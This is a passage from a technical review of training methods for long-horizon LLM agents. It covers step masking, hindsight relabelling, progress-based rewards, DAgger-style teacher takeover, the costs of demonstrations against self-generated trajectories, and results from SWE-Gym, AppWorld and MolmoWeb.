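Masking the failures made them useful, but the gain over training on successes alone was only 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Training the same model twice with different random seeds changed its score by 1.1 points on average, so much of the gain could be due to chance. A test that used only the failures is more convincing because the researchers repeated the training. Three models trained without masking scored 28.5% on average, and two trained with it scored 29.7%.

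Masking the steps marked as harmful in successful trajectories too lowered the score, possibly because of how the labels were defined. Claude was told to imagine the shortest correct path and mark steps that moved away from it as harmful, but in a successful trajectory, a detour may be how the agent found the bug. The labels were also unreliable. In a hand-labelled sample, people agreed with Claude on only 60% of the steps it marked as harmful.

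*WebSTAR* (2025) found the opposite with computer-use agents. It masked the weaker steps in successful trajectories, which left about half of the training data, and the agents performed consistently better. It scored each step by its expected contribution to success instead of its distance from an ideal path. This score is closer to $Q(h,a)$ in the formula, which may explain the different result, although the tasks and models also differed.

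Simple rules can find some defects without a model judge. In trajectories that pass their tests, *SWE-MeM* (2026) masks messages that are empty, repetitive, cut off or contain invalid tool calls. Its coding agent summarizes its earlier work to save space, and the rules also mask summaries that remove more than 80% or less than 20% of the selected text.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied masking to self-training. The researchers first fine-tuned a desktop agent on about 1,000 trajectories built with models such as Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA. The agent then attempted new tasks, programs checked the results, and a judge model masked redundant steps in the successes. The paper reports that agents trained without aggressive filtering of such steps could click the same place endlessly or choose conflicting actions on the same screen. This fits the formula, in which an outcome filter never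 reduces steps that don't affect the outcome.

The whole stage of training on filtered successes raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's score on the OSWorld desktop benchmark by 3.13 percentage points. The researchers did not measure the effect of masking separately.

For impossible tasks, they instead removed all the intermediate actions and kept only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. This avoids teaching the agent to click around aimlessly, but it could also teach it to give up without investigating. They found that agents quickly learned to recognize failure, but learning to recognize success depended on the number of examples of successful endings. Too many made the agent stop early, and too few kept it from stopping at all.

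### Keeping examples of recovery

In the survey *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object that selecting only successes can also discard the failed installations, wrong diagnoses and reversed changes from which an agent could learn to recover.

The objection applies most strongly to filters that keep only successes without errors. Such a filter would leave the agent with no training on what to do after an error, even though the agent would make several in a typical attempt. An ordinary outcome filter also keeps successes in which the agent repaired its mistakes, which made up 99% of successes at 100 steps in the earlier calculation. It still discards recoveries in attempts that later failed for another reason.

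*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* keeps unfinished teacher trajectories in which the agent used feedback to diagnose a problem and change its approach, but drops successful ones that relied on leaked answers. *VeriGraph* (2026) keeps a small share of trajectories with mistakes that the agent later corrected or worked around. It then splits the trajectories into separate training examples and discards those whose target action produced an error. When the target action corrects an earlier mistake, the mistake stays in the input.

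Xue and colleagues also created recovery examples from their agent's failures. They compared a failed attempt with a successful one and looked for the first step at which the actions differed although the screens were equivalent. From this point they built two preferences:

- At the mistaken step, the agent should prefer the better action to the one it took.
- At the next step, it should prefer to stop, notice the unexpected screen and plan a remedy, instead of carrying on.

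They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. This added 3.21 points, about as much as training on the filtered successes. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to recover and how much from avoiding the mistake. Slinko and colleagues leave a similar question open because they did not compare masking mistakes with removing them from the history.

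### Finding out what a failed attempt achieved

Hindsight relabelling can turn a failed attempt at one task into a correct example of another by changing the instruction. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but only put a mug in the fridge. The same trajectory is correct for the instruction "put a mug in the fridge".

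The researchers used trajectories from the agent they were training, Llama-3.2-1B. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, listed every goal the agent had achieved, including extra goals in successful attempts. It also marked which actions had helped to achieve each goal, and the researchers masked the other actions. They gave more weight to efficient trajectories and to those with more relevant steps, so that trivial goals would not dominate. They then trained the agent on a mix of the relabelled trajectories and the dataset's original demonstrations.

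The next table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, when the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations was available.

| Training method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes | 84.3% | 76.9% |
| Relabelling only the final goal of failed attempts | 75.7% | 70.2% |
| Full relabelling, without masking | 87.1% | 90.3% |
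| Full relabelling, with masking | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Filtered self-training brought no clear gain here, and relabelling only the failures made the agent worse. The benefit came from finding all the goals the agent had achieved. Masking mattered even more with fewer demonstrations. With 800 demonstrations, the full method gave 85.0% in familiar rooms, while relabelling without masking gave 62.9%, the same as using no relabelled data.

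Relabelling was much easier for the larger model than doing the tasks. It completed only 33.6% of tasks in familiar rooms when it acted as the agent, but 180 of the 200 relabelled trajectories that the researchers checked were correct. In one incorrect trajectory, the agent had cooled a tomato with the fridge, but the new instruction described putting the tomato inside.

The method also produces more data for tasks the agent tends to complete by accident. Tasks that involve examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and an agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded on only about 55% of such tasks. The gains were smaller in environments where fewer goals can be reached by accident. On WebShop, a simulated shop where each attempt ends with one purchase, the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

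### Estimating progress after the outcome is known

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, have the agent estimate how much each step contributed. Their method, RePro, asks the agent during an attempt what share of the task it has completed. After the attempt, the agent sees the whole trajectory and its outcome and estimates its progress at every step again. If these later estimates are $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the step at time $t$ earns an additional reward of

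$$r_t=\beta\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much progress counts. A step after which the estimate rises from 40% to 60% earns a positive reward, and one after which it falls earns a negative one.

Estimates of an agent's progress are more useful when they are made after the outcome is known. Simply prompting GPT-5.1 to estimate its progress before each WebShop action lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, a model given this kind of prompt counted a colour as selected when it was only available. First showing GPT-5.1 examples with estimates made after the outcome was known raised its success rate to 47.3%. Examples with random estimates also raised it, to 45.3%, so only part of the improvement came from the estimates.

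RePro trains on the agent's own trajectories using reinforcement learning instead of a filter, after a short initial stage with progress labels from DeepSeek-V4. It raised average WebShop success by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with reinforcement learning that only prompted for progress. Some of this gain came from the initial stage. RePro's best scores were 4.7 to 6.6 points higher than those of a version with the same initial stage but no progress rewards.

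### Teaching where the agent gets stuck

Another way to judge a step is to restart the environment from just after it and measure how often the agent succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for failed ALFWorld attempts in *Pushing the Error Frontier*, running 16 continuations from each tested position. The chance of success dropped at different points in different attempts. Running these tests throughout training would take too much compute, so their method, FrontierSD, looks for a sign that an attempt is going wrong that takes less compute to detect.

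It works on the agent's own trajectories in three stages:

1. It takes the five decisions at which the agent was least certain and asks the agent to choose again eight times at each, without carrying out the choices. If another action gets at least three votes and more than the original did, that decision is a candidate. Teaching starts at the candidate with the largest margin.
2. The agent looks at what happened next and writes a short rule, such as to check the requested colour before choosing a product.
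3. Training moves the agent's predictions without the rule towards its predictions with it, for as long as the rule makes a noticeable difference.

The agent first learned to write rules from examples labelled by another model, GLM-5.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole trajectories continued alongside the local teaching. The researchers varied the starting point of the teaching for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

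| Where teaching starts | ALFWorld success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Where new votes favour another action | 69.0% | 77.7 |
| Where a language model judges it useful | 68.7% | 75.2 |
| At the least certain decision | 67.1% | 75.3 |
| At the first step | 66.8% | 68.1 |
| At a random step | 63.5% | 66.7 |
| No local teaching | 59.5% | 70.8 |

On WebShop, teaching at the first step or a random step was worse than no local teaching, although these two versions also changed how much of the trajectory the agent saw when writing the rule. The three informed ways of choosing the position gave similar results, so the voting procedure adds little over simpler methods. Voting also detects only mistakes the agent is unsure about, so an agent that repeats the same wrong action all eight times would get no local teaching at that point.

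As training progressed, the teaching position moved later in the trajectory in seven of eight combinations of model and environment. For the 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the share of attempts with a teaching position fell from about 75% to 34%. Both changes would be expected if the agent had mastered the earlier steps.

### When longer supervision stops helping

The later part of a trajectory contains most of the opportunities to learn persistence and recovery, but training on all of it isn't always best. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 terminal trajectories generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained separate models on roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each trajectory and gave every model eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench task.

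| Tokens used per trajectory | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 83 | 51 hours |

Successful recoveries increased as supervision lengthened, up to 12,000 tokens. Beyond that, training took 15 hours longer without producing more successes, and the average successful attempt grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps. The researchers call this over-persistence, meaning that the agent keeps acting unnecessarily. They suggest that histories become more varied late in a trajectory, so the same number of examples teaches the model less about each situation. They acknowledge that this explains the plateau but not the over-persistence.

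Training on the first 8,000 tokens of every trajectory and then on a selection of longer ones gave better results. The selection favoured trajectories whose later parts were already assigned high probability by the model. Continuing to 16,000 tokens with the top three-quarters gave 126 successful attempts instead of 110. Using only the top half gave 122 and reduced total training time by 23%.

The selection rule accounts for only part of the improvement. At 16,000 tokens, training on the least likely half gave 120 successes, almost the same as training on the most likely half. At 12,000 tokens, the most likely half did better, with 121 successes against 112. The two-stage models were also trained for two additional passes over the selected trajectories. All of these trajectories came from a stronger model. An agent's own trajectories may have a different limit, because their later parts are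 already likely under the model that produced them.

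## What supervised data costs when tasks are long

Preparing an agent for a long task can involve five kinds of work: inventing the task, building an environment that can be reset to the same starting state, writing a check for whether the task was completed, recording a demonstration, and reviewing finished trajectories. Self-training always removes the need to record demonstrations, and the filter determines whether it removes any of the other work.

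| Work | Demonstrations | Self-training, supervised filter | Self-training, unsupervised filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the task | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Building a resettable environment | Often unnecessary | Needed | Needed |
| Writing a check | Unnecessary | Needed, unless people review every attempt | Unnecessary |
| Recording a demonstration | Needed | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
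| Reviewing trajectories | Usually needed | Needed if there is no automatic check | Unnecessary |

A person can record a demonstration once on an ordinary computer, whereas self-training requires an environment where the agent can start the same task many times and its mistakes can't delete anyone's files or send real emails.

### Recording a demonstration

Short demonstrations can be cheap. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 22,000 desktop tasks, averaging 18.6 steps, in six months from part-time annotators, many of them students. The annotators worked on their own computers, mostly chose their own tasks and recorded roughly ten an hour. Annotation cost about $20,000, or 90 cents a task, which implies pay of around $9 an hour.

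The recordings showed what people clicked but not why, and an agent trained on them without added reasoning completed only 4.4% of the tasks on the OSWorld benchmark. So the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step, at about 60 cents a task. This brought the total cost of the human dataset to about $32,000, more than a third of which paid for the model's reasoning. The researchers also accepted recordings with mistakes and used the model to identify the mistakes so that training could skip them.

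Longer demonstrations took far more work in *AgentHorizon*, the benchmark of near-identical task pairs. Lù and colleagues report that each of 850 recordings took four hours to annotate and just over three hours to review, for a total of 6,077.5 hours. The median task has 121 steps, about 6.5 times the *OpenCUA* average, but annotation took 40 times as long.

Length explains only part of the difference. The 850 recordings contain 166 hours of video, or about 12 minutes each, so performing the task on screen took up little of the four hours. Much of the rest presumably went into designing pairs of instructions that differed in exactly one important way, which ordinary training data wouldn't need. Review also took longer than planned, and the extra passes helped to triple the original estimate of 1,960 hours for the whole project.

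### Reviewing a trajectory

Labelling an existing trajectory takes much less time than making one. *AgentHorizon*'s reviewers spent an average of 15 minutes deciding whether a recording failed the swapped instruction and what type of failure it was. The two instructions in each pair differed in a known way, so finding an unexpected mistake would probably take longer. The benchmark's two other review stages averaged 1.7 and 1.2 hours per recording.

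Lù and colleagues paid between 9 and 66 cents per trajectory for model judges with tools, which they used through a developer's API, although these judges make the mistakes described earlier. Many projects combine model and human labeling. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft their labels because they considered it too expensive to annotate more than 63,000 steps entirely by hand.

### What laboratories pay

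Professional expertise costs more than nine dollars an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI, describes a former journalist who saw an advertisement for writing work starting at $45 an hour. The work was for Mercor, a company that supplies training data and has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. At the upper end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

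Laboratories pay more than these wages. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to figures from The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, four hours of work at $45 an hour would cost a laboratory about $270, and four hours of an attorney's time $2,400.

Much of this money pays for checks instead of demonstrations. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so laboratories hire professionals to write detailed grading criteria. On the journalist's first project, each task took several hours and involved writing a realistic request, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, which other workers then reviewed. In these fields, a supervised filter may save little human work on the first trajectory for each task, and the saving comes from reusing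 the criteria on later attempts.

Environments are a separate expense. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that an imitation of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI, and one mentioned prices around $300,000 for faithful copies of complex products such as Slack. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, and at 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each.

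Several interviewees put the price of a task, including its instructions and check, at $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive rights raise prices four- to fivefold. Buyers also want evidence that a task is possible, such as the model succeeding at least 2% to 3% of the time or a person completing it without having seen the solution. One founder said finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work.

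Total spending on data is large but well below spending on computing. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Barber and Denain note that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

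### The break-even success rate

Self-generated successes can be priced in the same way as demonstrations. Let $a$ be the cost of an attempt, $v$ the cost of checking it and $s$ the share of attempts that succeed. Let $T$ be the one-off cost of the task's check and environment, spread over $k$ attempts. If the filter makes no mistakes,

$$\text{cost per kept success}=\frac{a+v+T/k}{s}$$

Failed attempts need checking too, so the cost of checking is also divided by the success rate $s$. If a demonstration costs $D$, self-generation is cheaper when $s$ is above $(a+v+T/k)/D$.

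Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a demonstration costs $200, both realistic figures for tasks of about 100 steps. A demonstration that takes four hours at $45 an hour costs $180. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that the average attempt at a frontier training task uses around 100,000 tokens, which costs $1.50 at their price of $15 per million tokens. The table shows how the break-even rate changes when other costs are included.

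| Costs included | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt only | $2.00 | 1.0% |
| A model judge at $0.40 | $2.40 | 1.2% |
| A person at $45 an hour, 15 minutes per attempt | $13.25 | 6.6% |
| A $500 task with an automatic check, 64 attempts | $9.81 | 4.9% |
| A $500 task with an automatic check, 4 attempts | $127.00 | 63.5% |

The 1% figure therefore applies only when the tasks and checks already exist. If a developer has to buy them, self-generation is cheap only when the agent makes many attempts at each task. But an agent usually learns less from ten successes at one task than from ten demonstrations of different tasks, so the calculation makes self-generation look better than it is when $k$ is large.

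The calculation also has to be done separately for each task. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts overall may never succeed on a third of the tasks. Filtering yields no training data for those tasks, so a demonstration is the cheaper option whatever its price.

### How length changes both sides

Suppose an attempt costs $2 per 100 steps for the agent and $200 per 100 steps for a person. The agent then breaks even at a 1% success rate for tasks of any length, but its actual success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table uses the earlier assumption that each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single error ruins the attempt. It leaves out the cost of checking.

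| Steps | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | 90% | $0.22 | $20 |
| 100 | $2 | 37% | $5.46 | $200 |
| 300 | $6 | 4.9% | $122 | $600 |
| 500 | $10 | 0.66% | $1,522 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $20 | 0.004% | $463,000 | $2,000 |

Demonstrations become cheaper than filtered outputs beyond about 458 steps. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, the crossover would be at about 4,600 steps. The crossover depends much more on the agent's reliability than on wages. For the less reliable agent, doubling the price of demonstrations would raise it by only 69 steps.

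Real costs probably grow faster than task length. An agent usually rereads its history before each action, so later steps cost more. Human work may also grow faster than length. Annotation took about 19 seconds per step in *OpenCUA* and two minutes per step in *AgentHorizon*, but the projects' purposes were too different for these figures to establish a trend.

Failed attempts also tend to be longer than successful ones. *OpenCUA* reports results for its 72-billion-parameter agent under three step limits, and the last column is calculated from those results.

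| Step limit | Success rate | Steps in an average success | Steps in an average failure | Total steps run per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39.0% | 8.0 | 13.0 | 28 |
| 50 | 44.9% | 12.9 | 27.6 | 47 |
| 100 | 45.0% | 17.1 | 40.9 | 67 |

Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 increased the cost per success by about 44% and produced almost no additional successes. A low limit saves money but fills the training data with short solutions, which prepare agents poorly for long tasks.

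Stopping doomed runs early would be a better way to save. In Zhao and colleagues' study, most failed runs continued after recovery had become impossible. But a model that monitored runs in progress detected at most 29% of those that could no longer recover.

### A real acceptance rate

In *Marathoner*, the project on coding tasks that last for hours, Zhang and colleagues had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, or about 159,000 attempts if it tried each task once with each program. They kept the 40,820 trajectories that passed every test, or 26%. The rate was similar for all three programs, from 25% to 27%.

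At this rate, each kept trajectory takes about 3.9 attempts, so it would cost about $195 even if each attempt cost $50. A person probably couldn't produce one for that price, since half of the original tasks came from code changes of more than 1,000 lines.

*Marathoner* gives more reliable information about the acceptance rate than about how much computing was used. It says that Kimi K3 needed hours to solve the tasks and that 32 attempts ran at a time. Even at one hour each, 159,000 attempts would have taken almost seven months, but Kimi K3's technical report appeared only about two months before *Marathoner*. Either most attempts took much less than an hour or more than 32 ran at a time.

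The 26% is also the success rate of the teacher, Kimi K3. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, which initially scored zero on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks on which Kimi K3 scored 35.9%. Self-training would have started with far fewer successes, and perhaps none on the hardest tasks. Even Kimi K3 had no successes on at least 12,180 of the 53,000 tasks, because it had only 40,820 successes in total.

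### Supervision that already exists

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of the cost of creating tasks by using pull requests from public code repositories, as *daVinci-Agency* also did. The repository just before the change serves as the environment, the programmers' description becomes the instruction, and their tests are used to check the agent's work. If there was no description, the researchers used the release notes or had a model write an instruction from the code. They made 100,000 tasks this way. Buying that many would cost $20 million at $200 each, the bottom of the range Barber and Denain report.

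This approach works best in software, where people routinely save every version of their work and write automatic tests for it. It also has whatever faults those tests have. The solutions are also public, and Barber and Denain's interviewees warn that agents may search for them online or find them in later versions of the repository. *Marathoner*'s agents had internet access, so they could have looked up the original changes.

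Existing tasks can also be combined into longer ones without further human work. Zhang and colleagues joined 15,000 tasks in groups of five to make 3,000 longer tasks, each of which requires all five sets of tests to pass. However, successful attempts at these longer tasks should be rare. If the parts succeeded independently at the overall rate of 26%, only about 0.1% of attempts would pass.

### Whether cheap tasks waste computing power

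Erdil and colleagues argue that laboratories should not save a few hundred dollars by buying a task that teaches the model little, because the computing needed to train on it costs much more. They expected attempts to grow to about 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 each at their price per token. A reinforcement learning run with 64 attempts per task would then cost $480 per task, and reusing the task in five runs would bring this to $2,400. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, which is more than most of the prices that Barber and Denain later reported.

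The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Erdil and colleagues have a commercial interest in it because they run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Their estimate uses the price customers pay for tokens, which is probably higher than a developer's own cost. Whether an expensive task is justified also depends on how much wasted computing it would prevent, not just on the size of the computing bill.

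Suppose a $100 inspection reliably identifies tasks that can't teach the agent anything, such as those with a broken check. If each task would use $480 of computing, the inspection saves money when more than 21% of tasks are faulty. At $2,400 per task, that threshold falls to about 4%. With only four attempts per task, as in *BrowserAgent*, the computing costs $30, so the inspection would cost more than it could save. A small filtered self-training project can therefore reasonably use cheap tasks that would be wasteful in a large reinforcement learning run, as long as the faulty ones contribute few false positives.

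## Own outputs against human and teacher data

In experiments, the source of a successful trajectory greatly affects how useful it is, although the same source isn't always best. The break-even calculation left this out by counting all successful trajectories as equally useful. People and stronger models can demonstrate things the agent has never managed, but often in situations it wouldn't reach by itself. The agent's own trajectories come from situations it does reach, but they contain only what it can already do.

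### Why copying an expert can fail

Suppose an agent has learned from demonstrations and makes a mistake in a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps, as long as it is in situations that the expert also reached. Its first mistake may take it to a page that appears in no demonstration, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

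$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. With a mistake rate of 0.1%, this growth would mean about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 500 in a 1,000-step task. The underlying cause is a mismatch between training and deployment, called covariate shift.

A year later, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent does some of the acting, and at every step the expert states what it would have done. In round $i$, the actions come from the mixture

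$$\mu_i=\beta_i\,\pi_e+(1-\beta_i)\,\pi_i$$

where $\pi_e$ is the expert, $\pi_i$ is the current agent, and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of the actions, which usually falls towards zero over the rounds. The developer adds every situation, paired with the expert's answer, to the training data and retrains the agent. The agent therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. If recovering from a mistake costs at most $u$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $u\varepsilon T$. With $u=5$, that is half a step in the 100-step task and 5 steps in the 1,000-step task.

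The quadratic bound is less of a concern for tasks that end in a single pass or fail. An agent can fail such a task only once, and its chance of ever leaving the expert's path is at most $\varepsilon T$. Its failure rate therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon T$, or 10 percentage points in the 100-step example, even without DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that when the total reward is bounded and the agent trains on the logarithmic loss used for language models, the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result assumes that the agent can represent the expert's behaviour and that this behaviour is no harder to learn on longer tasks. A small model may be unable to represent the behaviour of a much larger one, so DAgger can still help in practice.

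### Having a stronger model take over

DAgger needs an expert at every step of every round, which would be very expensive with people but is affordable with a stronger model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to bug fixing. At each turn, either the student or the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was picked at random to act, and the teacher supplied the target action either way. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 27.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 29.8%.

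The best alternative, on-policy distillation, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower. In that method, the student takes all the actions and the teacher's probabilities serve as the training signal. The comparison suggests that having the teacher take some of the actions helps, because a weak student acting alone soon reaches states it can't recover from, where the teacher's guidance is of little use. However, the two methods also use different losses, which may explain part of the gap.

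In DAgger, the teacher's answers can't be tested when the student's action is the one carried out. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, avoided this by switching only once. The student started the task, and the expert took over at a random turn between 0 and 30. They ran unit tests on the finished patch, kept only the trajectories that passed, and masked the student's part. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

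Compared with training on complete expert trajectories, this raised SWE-bench Verified scores by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The final models scored 20.8% and 40.0%, so the gains are probably around 3 and 5 percentage points. Comparisons with other papers are less reliable. For example, an earlier 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% in its developers' tests but 36.4% in tests by Lauffer and colleagues.

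### SWE-Gym: own successes that made an agent worse

Lauffer and colleagues also found that training the student on its own complete trajectories could make it considerably worse, even after they removed every failed one. One of the first experiments on long coding tasks, published in December 2024, had the same result.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built 2,438 training tasks from bug reports in 11 Python repositories. Setting up the environments took about 200 hours of human work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then attempted the tasks, producing 491 trajectories that passed the tests, averaging 19 turns each. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these raised its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports, from 3.0% to 15.3%.

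The fine-tuned model then attempted each training task six times, producing 868 successful trajectories. The researchers trained the original model on these together with the 491 teacher trajectories. It scored 8.7%, a little over half the score from training on the teacher data alone. The drop is about 20 tasks out of 300, or roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

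Pan and colleagues suggested that a stronger base model or a more advanced training method might work better. The details point to some more specific causes:

- Even after learning from the teacher, the agent repeated the same action three times in a row on 18% of the test tasks. Lauffer and colleagues found that looping trajectories can pass the tests and do a great deal of damage, because they contribute many near-identical examples. They removed any trajectory with three identical actions or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
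- Only about 6% of the agent's 14,600 or so attempts succeeded, and tasks it could solve repeatedly would have supplied a disproportionate share. The researchers did not report limiting the number of successes per task in this experiment.
- In the later audit of SWE-Gym described earlier, about a quarter of the passing patches from a smaller model were false positives.

The agent's own trajectories were still useful for training a verifier, a model that predicts which attempts succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained one on trajectories from both the agent and the teacher, adding an equal number of failures. When the agent made 16 attempts at each task and the verifier chose one, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. In a separate test with eight attempts, a verifier trained on both sources reached about 27%, while one trained only on the teacher's trajectories levelled off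 at around 22%, apparently because its training data included none of this agent's mistakes.

Self-training did help in a second setup, MoatlessTools. In the first setup, the agent chose which commands to run. MoatlessTools instead takes the model through fixed stages, such as finding the relevant code and then editing it, which shortens the task and leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Without any training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite with MoatlessTools, compared with 3.0% in the first setup.

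The researchers had each model attempt 230 easier tasks 30 times each and kept at most two successes per task, preferring those with fewer turns. They fine-tuned each model on its own selected successes and repeated the process.

| Model | | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Tasks solved | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| | Attempts with no code changes | 56.3% | 29.0% | 23.3% |
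| 32 billion parameters | Tasks solved | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| | Attempts with no code changes | 24.3% | 18.3% | 9.7% |

The smaller model solved nine more tasks and the larger model solved two more. Both learned to submit a patch much more often, since every successful run includes one, but nearly all of the larger model's additional patches were wrong.

### AppWorld: own successes against reference solutions

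Training on the model's own successes helped much more on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. A typical request is to pay two friends what the user owes them after a trip, which requires finding their text messages first. Tests check that the agent made the right changes and no others. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-32B on at most 90 tasks. The harder test set in the table requires more complex sequences of actions and includes unfamiliar apps.

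| Training | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Reference solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Own successes, collected once | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Own successes, collected afresh as the agent improved | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

Training on the benchmark's reference solutions severely hurt the agent's performance, but these solutions were programs written to prove that each task is possible, not recorded human attempts. The researchers cut the programs into steps, used the programmers' comments as the agent's reasoning, and set every environment response to "Execution successful". Some programs rely on facts that an agent would have to look up. In one task, the agent must read a text message to learn which films to recommend, but the programmer already knew what the message said. The model memorized the training solutions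 almost perfectly and stopped gathering information. The result suggests that supervised data can do harm when it leaves out information gathering, but it doesn't show how recorded human attempts would have compared.

The agent's own successful attempts included that information gathering. The researchers sampled at 20 temperatures and kept trying until the agent succeeded or eight hours had passed. This produced 1,613 successes on 87 of the 90 tasks. Collecting smaller batches from the agent as it improved added another 10 points on ordinary tasks.

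LOOP, the researchers' own method, resembles GRPO but does not rescale rewards and reuses each batch for several updates. Its rewards give partial credit for the share of tests passed, whereas filtered self-training kept only complete successes. The 71.3% comes from the best training run, and the average over three runs was 66.4%. GRPO used the same rewards as LOOP. It did no better than filtered self-training on ordinary tasks but did better on harder ones, which fits the researchers' observation that filtered self-training overfitted more to the training tasks.

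After training with LOOP, the agent also consulted the documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed command about a third as often. These habits were already present in some of the agent's own attempts, and the rewards reinforced them without any demonstrations.

### People against a stronger model on the same web tasks

A stronger model can be a better teacher of web browsing than human demonstrations. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent that sees only screenshots. Crowdworkers recorded some of the trajectories, and a reviewer checked each recording. Most of the synthetic trajectories count as teacher data because they came from another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read a structured text version of each page. A model judge removed the failures.

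| Training trajectories | Number | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |
| Human, same tasks | 2,700 | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| Synthetic, same tasks | 2,700 | 53.0% | 16.8% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because the tasks and number of trajectories were the same. Agents trained on the synthetic data scored 17.6 and 7.8 points higher than those trained on human recordings, and 4.6 points higher on a third benchmark, DeepShop. Gupta and colleagues think that people explore more on unfamiliar websites, so their recordings contain detours that an agent imitates. Gemini could also see the names and functions of buttons in the page's structure, which let it take a more direct route.

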